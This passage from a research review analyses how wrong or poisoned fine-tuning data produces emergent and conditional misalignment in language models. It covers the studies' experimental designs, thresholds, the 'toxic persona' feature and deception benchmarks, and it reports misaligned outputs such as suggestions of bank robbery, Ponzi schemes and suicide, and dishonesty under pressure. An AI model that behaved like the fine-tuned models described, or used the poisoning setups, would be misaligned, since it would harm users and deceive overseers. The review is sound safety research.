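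A more likely cause is the fine-tuning itself, which all of these models shared. The paper's graphs plot the original GPT-4o at 100 percent correct data, but that model received no fine-tuning in the field. Ouyang and colleagues did not train a model on 6,000 correct answers, so they cannot separate the harm done by the errors from the effect of fine-tuning. Ten percent wrong data may damage the top grade as much as 50 percent does, and only a run on all-correct data could rule this out. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, included models fine-tuned on only correct medical advice, but measured their behaviour outside medicine.

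Fine-tuning can lower a model's grade without making it less knowledgeable. A model trained on short answers learns to write short answers, and a grader may rate a brief correct reply good instead of excellent. In an extreme example from *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026), the fine-tuned models' typical answer was about 20 characters long, compared with about 650 for the original model. Whether fine-tuning seemed to help or hurt depended on how much room the original model had to finish its reasoning.

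Fine-tuning can also damage a model's knowledge. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) tested Llama 3 models on factual questions and found that they did best after only 240 training examples. Ouyang and colleagues used 25 times that number. Training on more than 240 examples often made the models significantly worse, whatever the type of data.

### The same models on unrelated questions

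Ouyang and colleagues also asked their models questions unrelated to the training field. A language model scored the answers from 1 (good) to 5 (evil), and the table gives the percentage rated evil.

| Field and type of error | 10% to 50% wrong | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, obvious | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finance, obvious | 0 | 9.5 | 22.5 |
| Finance, subtle | 0 | 5.0 | 38.9 |
| Law, obvious | 0 | 2.3 | 29.7 |
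| Law, subtle | 0 | 0 | 46.5 |

Health is missing here because the paper's health table repeats the finance numbers in all ten rows. According to the text, subtle errors made answers less moral in finance and law but not in health, so the real health results must differ from the finance results.

In finance and law, it took no more wrong data to produce bad answers within the field than to produce evil answers outside it. When half the examples were obviously wrong, the finance model gave bad financial advice on 10 percent of questions but had an evil rate of zero. Outside the field, subtle errors had a larger effect than obvious ones at 90 percent corruption, but a smaller effect at 75 percent. The paper's warning that even small amounts of subtle error are "uniquely dangerous" therefore goes beyond its data.

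Some of the harmful answers look more like ignorance than malice. One, from a finance model, was to pour water on a pan of burning oil. Another was to wear ordinary sneakers for work on the roof of a three-story building. The zeros for code are surprising given what Betley and colleagues found with insecure code. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that programming has too little in common with social behaviour, but the earlier finding shows that this cannot be true of all code.

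### Code models trained on flawed and cleaned data

For code, *Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison missing from the GPT-4o experiment. The researchers collected 4.4 million Python functions with descriptions from a public code collection. Semgrep, a program that searches code for known problems, flagged 4.98 percent of them, and another 0.84 percent had syntax errors. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-Coder, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on all of the functions and another on only the clean ones. Each copy then wrote 551,641 functions from descriptions it had not seen in training.

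| | Original model | Fine-tuned on all data | Fine-tuned on cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions flagged by Semgrep | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with syntax errors | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| Test problems solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |

Removing about 6 percent of the training data cut the share of flagged functions by more than half but made no significant difference to how many of 164 programming problems the model solved. At this level, flawed examples led the model to reproduce flaws without making it less able to write working code.

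The model trained on all the data produced fewer flagged functions than the original, so comparing only those two would have made the flawed examples seem harmless or even useful. The harm is visible only in a comparison with the model trained on cleaned data. A test of 100 questions, the number Ouyang and colleagues used for code, would also be too small to distinguish reliably between failure rates of 5.85 and 2.16 percent.

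The flaws were also much milder than an obviously wrong answer. Over half of the issues in the training data were breaches of good practice, most often failing to specify a text encoding when opening a file. Only a fifth of the flagged functions, or about 1 percent of the training set, had a security issue. After cleaning, security issues in the output fell by about 45 percent, from roughly 5,000 to 2,800, while issues of all kinds fell by 69 percent. Improta and colleagues used Semgrep both to clean the data and to judge the results, so their experiment cannot show whether cleaning reduced flaws that Semgrep does not recognize.

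*Clean Code, Better Models* (2025) found a similar effect on code smells, which are signs of poor design that make a program harder to maintain. Three models fine-tuned on cleaned Python data produced 61 to 83 percent fewer code smells than the same models fine-tuned on the original data. Fine-tuning on the original data also made the models about 5 to 22 percent worse on this measure than before, according to the published reductions. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025) similarly reports that fine-tuning on secure code improved security without making the programs less useful.

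Xia and Alalfi (2025) provide much weaker evidence in *Taught by the Flawed*. They removed the 6 percent of functions that a security scanner had flagged and compared models trained with and without them on five prompts, but most of the output was too broken to judge. In the one informative case, the model trained on all the data wrote a database query open to SQL injection, while the other model used a safer form.

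### When wrong solutions are useful

Some training examples fail a test but still contain a lot that is worth learning. Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCodeReasoning*, fine-tuned a model with 14 billion parameters on solutions to programming contest problems. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, had written the solutions along with its reasoning. The researchers compared three training sets:

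| Training data | Examples | Score on new contest problems |
|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 445,618 | 54.1 |
| Only solutions that passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0 |
| Only solutions that failed the tests | 151,251 | 52.3 |

Ahmad and colleagues got a better result from training on failed solutions than from training on the same number of correct ones. The failed solutions were for harder problems, so the model probably learned from the reasoning even when the final program was wrong. The experiment shows that filtering for correctness can remove difficult and valuable material, but not that errors themselves help, because correct solutions to equally hard problems might have worked even better.

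Filtering had the opposite effect in *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), raising the share of problems solved on the first try on three benchmarks. The filter removed 33 to 72 percent of the examples, depending on the benchmark. The paper cautions that this also changed the mix of tasks and the amount of training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the wrong solutions. In *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025), removing or rewriting wrong examples made little difference.

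### Random errors and plausible ones

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) has the all-correct comparison and a series of corruption levels, though it uses small, older models and general language tasks. To create errors, the researchers swapped positive and negative labels on reviews, or replaced an answer or a translation with one from an unrelated example. They tested every model on clean data. These are the results for two of their three models, on a different scale for each task:

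| Task and model | All correct | 20% wrong | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review sentiment, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Review sentiment, Llama 2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions about a text, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Questions about a text, Llama 2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| Translation, Llama 2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

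At 20 percent corruption, the losses ranged from almost nothing to about 7 points. Some of the larger differences must come from chance variation between training runs. On questions about a text, Llama 2 scored 52.2 when trained with 30 percent wrong answers and 73.9 with 40 percent, and the extra errors are unlikely to have helped. Sentiment scores fell steeply partly because the task has only two labels, so labels that are wrong half the time carry no information.

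Mistakes in the question matter much less than mistakes in the answer. In the same experiments, typing and grammar errors in the input rarely lowered scores by more than a point or two. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) garbled up to 100 percent of the instructions by deleting, shuffling, replacing or misspelling words, but left the answers intact. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters scored 74.3 whether none or all of its training instructions were garbled. Badly written questions are therefore a poor reason to discard forum threads with good answers.

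Plausible errors did more damage than random ones in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), which trained a small classifier on 2,818 examples. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points when 20 percent of the labels were wrong at random, and by 7.4 points when the same share was switched between categories that are easy to confuse. Random errors are spread over many wrong categories, whereas plausible ones are concentrated in a few and so compete more strongly with the right label.

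This seems to conflict with the GPT-4o results, where subtle errors did less harm within the field at most levels, but the two kinds of error differ. Unlike a wrong label, which has no correct part, a subtly wrong essay about municipal bonds can be wrong in many different ways, and most of its sentences may be true. The classifier result is therefore a better guide to a mistake that a corpus repeats in the same form, such as an obsolete rule or a copied insecure snippet, than to scattered mistakes in long answers.

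Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and a checker rewards the ones it accepts, shows a similar contrast. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a model's first-try score fell only from 85.6 to 82.2 percent when the checker accepted a random half of the wrong answers, but systematic mistakes could make training stall at a low level or collapse. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports losses of up to 11.4 percent as the share of wrong reference answers increased. These percentages do not transfer directly to SFT, where the model imitates the wrong answer itself.

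### Planted medical falsehoods

A study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025 found harm at a far smaller fraction. Replacing as little as 0.001 percent of a model's training data with medical misinformation significantly increased the risk of harmful output, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre whose researchers led the work. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the increase in harmful completions as 4.8 percent.

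The 0.001 percent is a share of a huge general training corpus, most of which has nothing to do with medicine. The false text concentrated on medical topics, so it made up a much larger share of the training text on those topics. In the GPT-4o experiment, 10 percent wrong data means one in ten examples from the field itself. The two numbers are compatible, and 0.001 percent is not a safety limit for a fine-tuning set. The falsehoods behind the 0.001 percent figure were also deliberate, whereas most mistakes on a health website are not coordinated.

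The affected models still did as well as before on standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores would have seen no problem. Direct questions can also fail to reveal damage. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) compared models trained on false documents with models trained on matching truthful ones. Some models still gave the right answer when asked for a fact, but leaned towards the false version when a decision in a game depended on it. A second test used misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The models kept asserting that police had arrested people for arson even when they no longer repeated the posts' inflated number of arrests.

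## How much wrong data does it take to change behaviour outside the field?

Published estimates vary widely. In one experiment, 1 percent of bad medical advice in the training data seemed enough to make a model less honest. In another, a model trained on a mixture of secure and insecure code gave malicious answers only when 75 percent of the code was insecure. Ouyang and colleagues likewise saw no evil answers to unrelated questions until three quarters of the data was wrong. The experiments used different models, bad data and tests, and the choice of test alone can move the threshold from above 90 percent to 5 percent.

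### Wrong health advice and insecure code

Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-4o on training sets in which every answer was bad. They used wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and separately used insecure code. All of these sets caused emergent misalignment, but the matching sets of correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

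The test had 44 prompts, and GPT-4o graded the answers. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or encouraged something illegal or unethical. An answer that only expressed a wish for more power did not count.

The researchers then mixed good and bad answers, keeping every training set at 6,000 examples. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment was visible when 25 percent of the answers were wrong. With insecure code it took 75 percent, and even then the effect was mild.

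Part of this gap may come from the test. Ten of the 44 prompts concern health, such as a request for help with a hangover, and none is a programming task, so the test is closer to the health data than to the code. Models trained on code also tend to answer with code, which the grader did not count as misaligned. Wang and colleagues themselves attribute the weaker effect of insecure code to how they generated the advice data, not to anything special about programming.

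The 25 percent figure is not a safe limit either. It is the smallest share of wrong health advice at which this test showed an effect, and the researchers point out that deliberately planted bad data has changed models' behaviour at much smaller fractions.

### A warning sign inside the model

Wang and colleagues also looked for changes inside the models. When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The individual numbers are hard to interpret, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each list as a sum of a few recurring patterns:

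h ≈ Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ

Here h is the list of activations, dᵢ is a fixed pattern called a feature, and aᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. For any one token, nearly all aᵢ are zero. The autoencoder learned about 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's activations on a sample of its pretraining text.

To find the features behind emergent misalignment, the researchers ran the 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and picked the 1,000 features whose activity increased most. They then added each feature's pattern to the original GPT-4o's activations while it answered. For ten of these features, adding the pattern made the original model misaligned and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less so, which shows that these features help cause the behaviour.

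The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues named "toxic persona", is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, such as quotations from them in pretraining text. They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters in pretraining, including malicious ones. Bad advice is more probable coming from a malicious character, so fine-tuning on such advice can lower the loss by making that character more active. The character's other habits then appear in answers to unrelated questions.

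In the mixtures for both insecure code and health advice, this feature was already substantially more active when 5 percent of the examples (300 of 6,000) were bad. The misalignment score was still zero at that point.

The feature's increased activity suggests that the data had begun to change the model before the test could detect it. A test with different questions might have detected the change at a lower share of bad data. The increased activity is weaker evidence of bad behaviour, and the experiment does not show that a model trained on 5 percent bad data would ever harm anyone. The feature did separate every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison, but the researchers had selected it because it was more active in some of those same misaligned models.

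### Safe on ordinary questions, misaligned on coding prompts

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code from the original emergent misalignment study and ordinary chat with harmless answers written by GPT-4.1. They trained at least three models for each share of insecure code and sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions from the original study.

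They asked every question in two ways, once on its own and once with a system prompt, which is an instruction that the model receives before the conversation. They used the system prompt to tell the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a piece of text in Python code. It contained no harmful request. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
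|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4 | 22.3 | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% | below 0.4 | 25.0 | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

A developer who asked only the plain questions would have concluded that even training data with 90 percent insecure code was nearly harmless. With the coding prompt, the models still gave some misaligned answers when only 5 percent of the data was insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, because it appears only when a prompt resembles the bad training data. The misaligned answers had the same broad range as in the original study, including harmful advice and extreme views, and were not about code.

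Diluting the insecure code had little effect on GPT-4o over most of this range. Cutting its share from 90 to 20 percent lowered the rate of misaligned answers with the coding prompt by less than three percentage points. On some questions, more insecure code led to fewer misaligned answers. When the researchers offered GPT-4o one wish, the rate went up and down as the share of insecure code increased. They trained six models at each of 20, 50 and 90 percent, and the confidence intervals for the highest and lowest rates did not overlap, so the variation is unlikely to be due to chance.

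The coding prompt is artificial, but placing the question inside the code of a web application also raised the rate, as did a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. The note had a weaker effect, but a real user might write it. Dubiński and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from another company, on a mix of chat and bad advice about computer security. It seemed aligned until they asked it to explain the answer as if to a complete beginner.

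They suggest that fine-tuning can lower the loss on bad examples in two ways. The model can become more malicious in general, or it can become malicious only when a prompt looks like those examples. If the training set also contains harmless chat, general malice makes the chat answers less probable and so raises the loss on them. Malice limited to coding prompts doesn't raise that loss, so mixing in chat would favour it.

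This may also explain why Wang and colleagues saw misalignment on ordinary questions at 75 percent insecure code, while Dubiński and colleagues saw almost none at 90 percent. Wang and colleagues diluted the insecure code with secure code, which doesn't directly teach the model how to answer a question on politics or money, as the chat data used by Dubiński and colleagues did. The two teams also used different questions and scoring rules, so the comparison is only suggestive.

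The coding results also cast doubt on the earlier finding that insecure code framed as educational does not cause misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same educational data and again saw almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. When they added a note about preparing class materials to the questions, 7.1 percent of the answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3 percent.

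### Good data after the bad

The order of training also matters. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. Training it on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 percent of answers misaligned.

Dubiński and colleagues repeated this with up to 10,000 examples of harmless chat, again using GPT-4o. After the full 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 0.41 percent of its answers with the coding prompt were still misaligned. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

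That remainder is small compared with the effect of mixing. The two stages together used 6,000 insecure examples and 10,000 harmless ones, so 37.5 percent of the data was insecure. When the researchers mixed the two kinds from the start, training on 20 percent insecure data led to 22.3 percent misaligned answers with the same prompt. A threshold from a mixed training set therefore does little to predict the behaviour of a model trained first on bad data and then on a large amount of good data.

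### Poisoned fish recipes

In the coding mixtures, the bad examples looked nothing like the good ones. Dubiński and colleagues also built training sets in which good and bad examples were all recipes in the same style and differed only in subject. Every fish or seafood recipe contained something dangerous, such as crushed oleander leaves, which are toxic, in a recipe for baked cod. All the other recipes were safe. The dangerous recipes made up 10, 20 or 30 percent of each set.

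The researchers wrote a second version of each of their eight questions with a reference to fish or the sea. These are three of the results for GPT-4o with 20 percent poisoned recipes:

| Question | Misaligned answers, plain version | Misaligned answers, sea version |
|---|---|---|
| How to make money quickly (in the maritime industry) | 0% | 4.3% |
| Whom to invite from history to a dinner (a seafood dinner) | 0% | 1.4% |
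| What to do when bored (on a fishing trip) | 0% | 8.7% |

The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so that test would not have revealed the problem.

These rates are much lower than those with the coding prompt, and each comes from only about 100 answers. A true rate of up to about 3 percent could still produce zero in 100. The pattern across questions is more convincing than any single row, because the sea versions had higher rates than the plain ones for both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 at every share of poisoned recipes.

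The paper is inconsistent about GPT-4.1. According to the main text, the model gave no misaligned answers to plain questions with any of the mixtures. According to the appendix, it gave misaligned answers to several plain questions when 10 percent of the recipes were poisoned, and the problem grew with the share. If the appendix is right, 10 percent was enough to change this model's behaviour even without a reminder of the training data. That is well below the 25 percent at which Wang and colleagues saw an effect with health advice.

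The average error rate of a training set can also mislead. Poisoned recipes made up 20 percent of the recipe set, but they included every fish recipe and no others. Real errors also cluster by subject, though less perfectly, as with the insecure Java answers about SSL/TLS on Stack Overflow. A model trained on those answers might learn to associate bad answers with SSL/TLS. Nobody seems to have tested this with a real source, and a weak cipher is very different from a recipe meant to poison someone.

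### Honesty after a little bad medical advice

The smallest threshold comes from *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They took 10,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, and mixed in bad medical advice at rates from 1 percent (about 100 bad examples) to 50 percent. They then trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on these mixtures.

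The main test, MASK, measures whether a model contradicts itself under pressure. A neutral question first establishes what the model believes. Another prompt then gives the model a reason to lie, for instance by casting it as a representative of a company whose product is under investigation for harmful substances. A higher score means the model's statements match its beliefs more often.

With 1 percent bad medical data, Qwen's honesty score on one part of the test fell by about a quarter compared with the original model. Hu and colleagues put the fall for Llama at 8 percent, but their table of results does not match this. It gives the following honesty scores for Llama on three parts of the test:

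| Training data | Provided facts | Disinformation | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.8 | 48.0 | 70.8 |
| Alpaca only | 62.8 | 42.4 | 29.2 |
| 1% bad medical data | 50.4 | 28.8 | 29.2 |
| 2% | 43.1 | 28.0 | 18.8 |
| 5% | 44.2 | 28.0 | 24.0 |
| 10% | 39.4 | 39.2 | 17.7 |
| 20% | 33.9 | 27.2 | 15.6 |
| 30% | 35.8 | 28.8 | 21.9 |

Hu and colleagues report the fall on provided facts, where the model with 1 percent bad data scored slightly higher than the original but 20 percent lower than the model trained on Alpaca alone. The second comparison is the right one because those two models differ only in the bad data. By that measure, 1 percent bad data did more damage to Llama than the 8 percent figure suggests.

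In the statistics column, training on the harmless Alpaca data alone cut the score from 70.8 to 29.2, and adding 1 percent bad medical data made no further difference. Anyone who compared only the mixture with the original model would have blamed the medical data for the whole fall. The fall in excellent answers that Ouyang and colleagues measured raises the same problem.

Hu and colleagues also used DeceptionBench, a set of 180 scenarios in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. A response counts as deceptive if the reasoning agrees with the model's belief but the final answer does not. For Qwen, they repeated the test with Dolly, another public instruction set, instead of Alpaca. The table gives the percentage of deceptive responses.

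| Bad medical data | Llama with Alpaca | Qwen with Alpaca | Qwen with Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 18.9 | 25.2 |
| 2% | – | 22.8 | 24.6 |
| 5% | 21.1 | 25.0 | 21.5 |
| 10% | 26.0 | 26.1 | 22.9 |
| 20% | 23.5 | 26.3 | 25.4 |
| 30% | 30.6 | – | 19.2 |
| 50% | 26.7 | – | 25.4 |

The numbers are too noisy to support either of the researchers' conclusions, that Qwen becomes clearly more deceptive with only 2 percent bad data and that Llama needs about 30 percent. Only the middle column rises steadily. Llama's deception rate falls again at 50 percent bad data, and Qwen's shows no trend when the harmless data comes from Dolly. With 180 scenarios, a rate near 25 percent has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, and Qwen's increase at 2 percent bad data is seven more deceptive responses.

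The honesty scores are better evidence, because most of them fell well below the score of the model trained on Alpaca alone. But they measure something much milder than malice. The original Llama was honest on fewer than half of the provided facts, so a small change in its tendencies could alter many answers. The original GPT-4o almost never gives malicious answers, so a change of the same size might produce none in a few hundred attempts. The difference between a threshold of 1 percent and one of 25 percent is therefore probably due in part to how sensitive each test is.

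Hu and colleagues found no systematic loss of ability in mathematics, programming or general knowledge with the mixtures they tested. A developer running ordinary benchmarks would therefore have had no warning, as with the planted medical falsehoods described earlier.

### Failures added to real training data

Recipes and insecure code are unusual in a chat model's training data. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) added bad examples to two collections that developers actually use for fine-tuning: UltraChat, a large set of conversations on many subjects, and Dolci, a set of instructions and answers from the developers of the Olmo models. They trained on samples of 1,000 examples, with 0, 10, 25 or 50 percent of the examples replaced by bad ones.

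The bad examples were less extreme than ones about poison or bank robbery. In the bad UltraChat examples, the assistant sycophantically agreed with the user's flawed business ideas. In the Dolci ones, it either hid uncertainty, for example by stating a financial forecast as fact, or gave made-up information. These faults resemble those of real advice sites more than insecure code without a warning resembles a normal chat.

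Chen and colleagues tested for 16 kinds of failure, from sycophancy to resisting shutdown. For each, they wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option, and had the model answer every question 20 times. They counted a failure as having emerged only if the model chose the misaligned option significantly more often than before, and if the increase was larger than harmless fine-tuning would normally cause in that model. The second condition addresses the problem in the Alpaca results, where harmless data alone changed the scores.

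Chen and colleagues report that failures emerged slightly more often as the share of sycophantic examples in the UltraChat mixtures rose from 0 to 50 percent, with no sharp threshold. They describe no trend by share for the Dolci mixtures. The evidence is thin, since they trained only two to four models on the UltraChat mixtures and three on the Dolci ones.

The clean data may have hidden some of the effect. Fine-tuning on 1,000 unaltered UltraChat examples already raised the rate of misaligned choices by 1.3 percentage points in GPT-4.1 and by 2.1 points in the small model Qwen3.5-4B, averaged over 15 kinds of failure. With 244 of those examples deleted at random, the small model's increase nearly doubled, to 4.1 points. If the choice of harmless examples can matter this much, the effect of a modest share of bad ones is hard to isolate.

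One other result suggests that 10 percent sycophantic data did have some effect. Chen and colleagues mixed 900 UltraChat examples with 100 sycophantic ones, then removed the examples that their forecasting method flagged. This made the increase in misaligned choices 26 percent smaller in Qwen3.5-4B and 59 percent smaller in Nemotron-3 Super, a much larger model. But the method also flags examples in unaltered UltraChat, so the 100 sycophantic examples may not account for the whole difference.

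### Why there is no single threshold

Chen and colleagues have the broadest evidence on what determines the outcome. Their training data for the forecaster covers 2,336 combinations of a model, a dataset and a kind of failure, and a failure emerged in 574 of them. They calculated how much of the variation each factor could explain:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Kind of failure tested | 8% |
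| Dataset | 33% |
| Model | 19% |
| Remainder, including how each model reacts to each dataset | 40% |

The dataset accounts for more of the variation than either of the other two factors, but the remainder is larger. Some of that remainder is noise, and the shares depend partly on the order in which the researchers entered the factors. Even so, its size is a reason not to assume that two models will react to the same data in the same way. The mixtures of insecure code are further evidence of this, since GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers far more often than GPT-4o after training on the same examples.

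A percentage also leaves out how many bad examples there were and what the good ones contained. One percent of the Alpaca mixture was about 100 bad answers, while 5 percent of the sets that Wang and colleagues used was 300. None of these experiments varied the number of bad examples while holding their share constant, so they cannot show which matters more. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a single subject leaves strong traces of that subject in a model's activations, and that mixing in unrelated text mostly removes them. Models trained only on bad examples may therefore be a poor guide to models trained on a varied corpus.

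The threshold depends on the model, the kind of bad data and the test. The 25 percent threshold from Wang and colleagues applies to GPT-4o, subtly wrong health advice and their 44 prompts, so it isn't a general limit for medical data. Nor do the near-zero rates at 90 percent insecure code show that a model is safe for programmers, because they will send it the kind of prompts that brought out the misaligned answers.

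## Do natural errors act like the errors written for experiments?

The most direct evidence suggests that natural errors don't act like the errors written for experiments. In most of the experiments described so far, a language model wrote the wrong answers on request. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mistakes that people had made, the models that stayed coherent gave misaligned answers less than 1 percent of the time. But this test could have missed a slower effect. A growing share of web text also now comes from language models, as the wrong answers in most of the experiments did.

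### GPT-4o trained on human mistakes

Wang and colleagues used three sources of bad human data, each with a good counterpart:

| Source | Bad set | Good set |
|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul, functions from public code repositories | 6,000 vulnerable functions | 6,000 secure functions |
| Public answers to mathematics questions | 5,039 low-quality answers | 3,516 high-quality answers |
| Public questions and answers on many subjects | 1,876 broken or policy-violating items | 6,000 ordinary items |

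The functions came without prompts, so GPT-4o wrote the prompts, and it also selected the functions it rated most insecure. The items in the last row's bad set were bad for reasons other than wrong answers, such as referring to a graph the model was not given. Therefore, only the code and mathematics sets test natural errors.

After only 5 to 10 training steps, some models had moderate to high misalignment scores, but they had also become incoherent, and the two rose together. This happened even with harmless training data. One model trained on ordinary Python functions suggested that a user keep a neighbour off the lawn by putting up a sign and, if that failed, urinating on the grass every morning.

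The researchers then excluded models that gave incoherent answers more than 5 percent of the time (or 15 percent by a looser definition). Among the remaining models, misalignment was below 1 percent for every dataset, good or bad.

Two further results suggest that this was not emergent misalignment. Models trained on the bad datasets gave only slightly more misaligned answers than models trained on the good ones, and not consistently. The "toxic persona" feature, which synthetic errors had strongly activated, was barely active.

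### Why human text disrupts the model

Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is the difference between human writing and GPT-4o's own. Fine-tuning on human text trains the model to produce words to which it assigns low probability. These words have a large −log p in the training loss, so they change the model more than words it would have produced anyway.

To test whether mistakes in the training data caused the models' misaligned answers, researchers had GPT-4o make minimal changes to the answers in four of the datasets. Many of the changes were hard to notice at a glance, yet models trained on the rewritten answers were less incoherent and less misaligned. If the mistakes had been the cause, a light rewrite should not have reduced the effect. The test is not conclusive, because GPT-4o may have corrected some of the mistakes.

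The limit on incoherence may also have hidden emergent misalignment. Models could become incoherent within 10 steps, so some of those that met the limit had probably seen only a small part of their training data. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that emergent misalignment appears late in fine-tuning, when the model has almost finished learning the task, so a test that stops early could miss it.

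Wang and colleagues do not rule out emergent misalignment from human data. They consider it more likely if the data is clearly malicious, or if the model was not trained with reinforcement learning before fine-tuning.

### A model without safety training

For internal tests, OpenAI also has a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o that it never trained to refuse harmful requests. This model gave misaligned answers 7 percent of the time before any further fine-tuning. In about half of those answers, it recommended suicide to someone who had asked for help with an ordinary problem.

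When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned this model on harmless human data, its misalignment score rose to as much as three times the original level, though its answers stayed coherent. Vulnerable human code also raised the score. The misaligned answers were mostly of the same kinds as before, whereas synthetic bad advice made the model misaligned in many new ways. Human data therefore seems to have amplified an existing fault instead of creating a general one. A developer could not have predicted this from the data's error rate, since correct human answers also raised the score.

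### Human stories about villains

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested human text that seemed especially likely to cause misalignment. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated features linked to misaligned behaviour, and found many about villains, manipulation and domination. They gave each selected document a matching prompt, and had GPT-4o-mini tidy the text without changing its content or tone. For comparison, GPT-4o-mini also used each document as the starting point for an entirely new prompt and answer. These are some of the results for the open model Gemma 3 27B:

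| Training data | Learning rate | Misaligned | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 human documents | 0.00001 | 0.8% | 4.2% |
| 1,000 human documents | 0.00001 | 2.5% | 20.0% |
| 1,000 human documents | 0.0001 | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| 1,000 synthetic answers | 0.00001 | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| 1,000 synthetic answers | 0.0001 | 10.4% | 9.6% |

Vetter and colleagues conclude that human documents do not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while synthetic answers on the same themes do. At the lower learning rate (the size of each training step), the results were nearly the same: 2.5 and 2.1 percent of answers were misaligned, or six and five of the 240 answers from each model. The difference is clear at the higher learning rate, where training on the human documents made nearly a third of the answers incoherent. This supports the idea that human writing disrupts a model, but it doesn't show what a model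 that stayed coherent would learn from the same text.

The subject of the documents also mattered. Synthetic answers that GPT-4o-mini generated from random web pages led to a misalignment rate of only 4.0 percent at the higher learning rate. But a story about a villain is not a mistake, so the experiment is evidence about human writing in general rather than human error. Vetter and colleagues say they know of no study in which fine-tuning on human data caused emergent misalignment.

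### Honest mistakes and deliberate falsehoods

Most people who post a wrong answer believe it, whereas the models that wrote wrong answers for these experiments were instructed to do so. A model trained on an answer cannot tell whether its author meant to be wrong, but it may already contain information that contradicts the answer. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters.

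They created wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted them into five levels of wrongness, and fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.6-27B on each level separately. For example, an answer that places the Eiffel Tower in Madrid is mildly wrong, while one that has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico is extremely wrong. They measured belief as the probability that the original model gave to a wrong answer when the correct one was also offered.

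The lower the probability the original model assigned to the training answers, the more misaligned it became after training. When the training answers were mathematical, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 percent after training on the mildest errors to over 60 percent after training on the worst. None of the training answers contained harmful advice.

This suggests that honest mistakes do less harm than invented ones, because people rarely make mistakes as absurd as the floating tower. Outdated answers could be an exception. A model that has learned the current patent rule will give the old one a low probability, even if the person who posted it in 2009 was sincere.

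Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also trained models on one false fact each, using two kinds of dataset. For the first, they told the model that wrote the training answers to assert the false fact and never admit it was false. For the second, they described to the model a world in which the fact was true. They removed these instructions before training. The second kind of dataset caused less misalignment for 11 of 12 facts. Someone who makes an honest error also writes as if the error were true, so real errors may be closer to the second kind. But all of these errors were synthetic, and every answer in a bad dataset was wrong.

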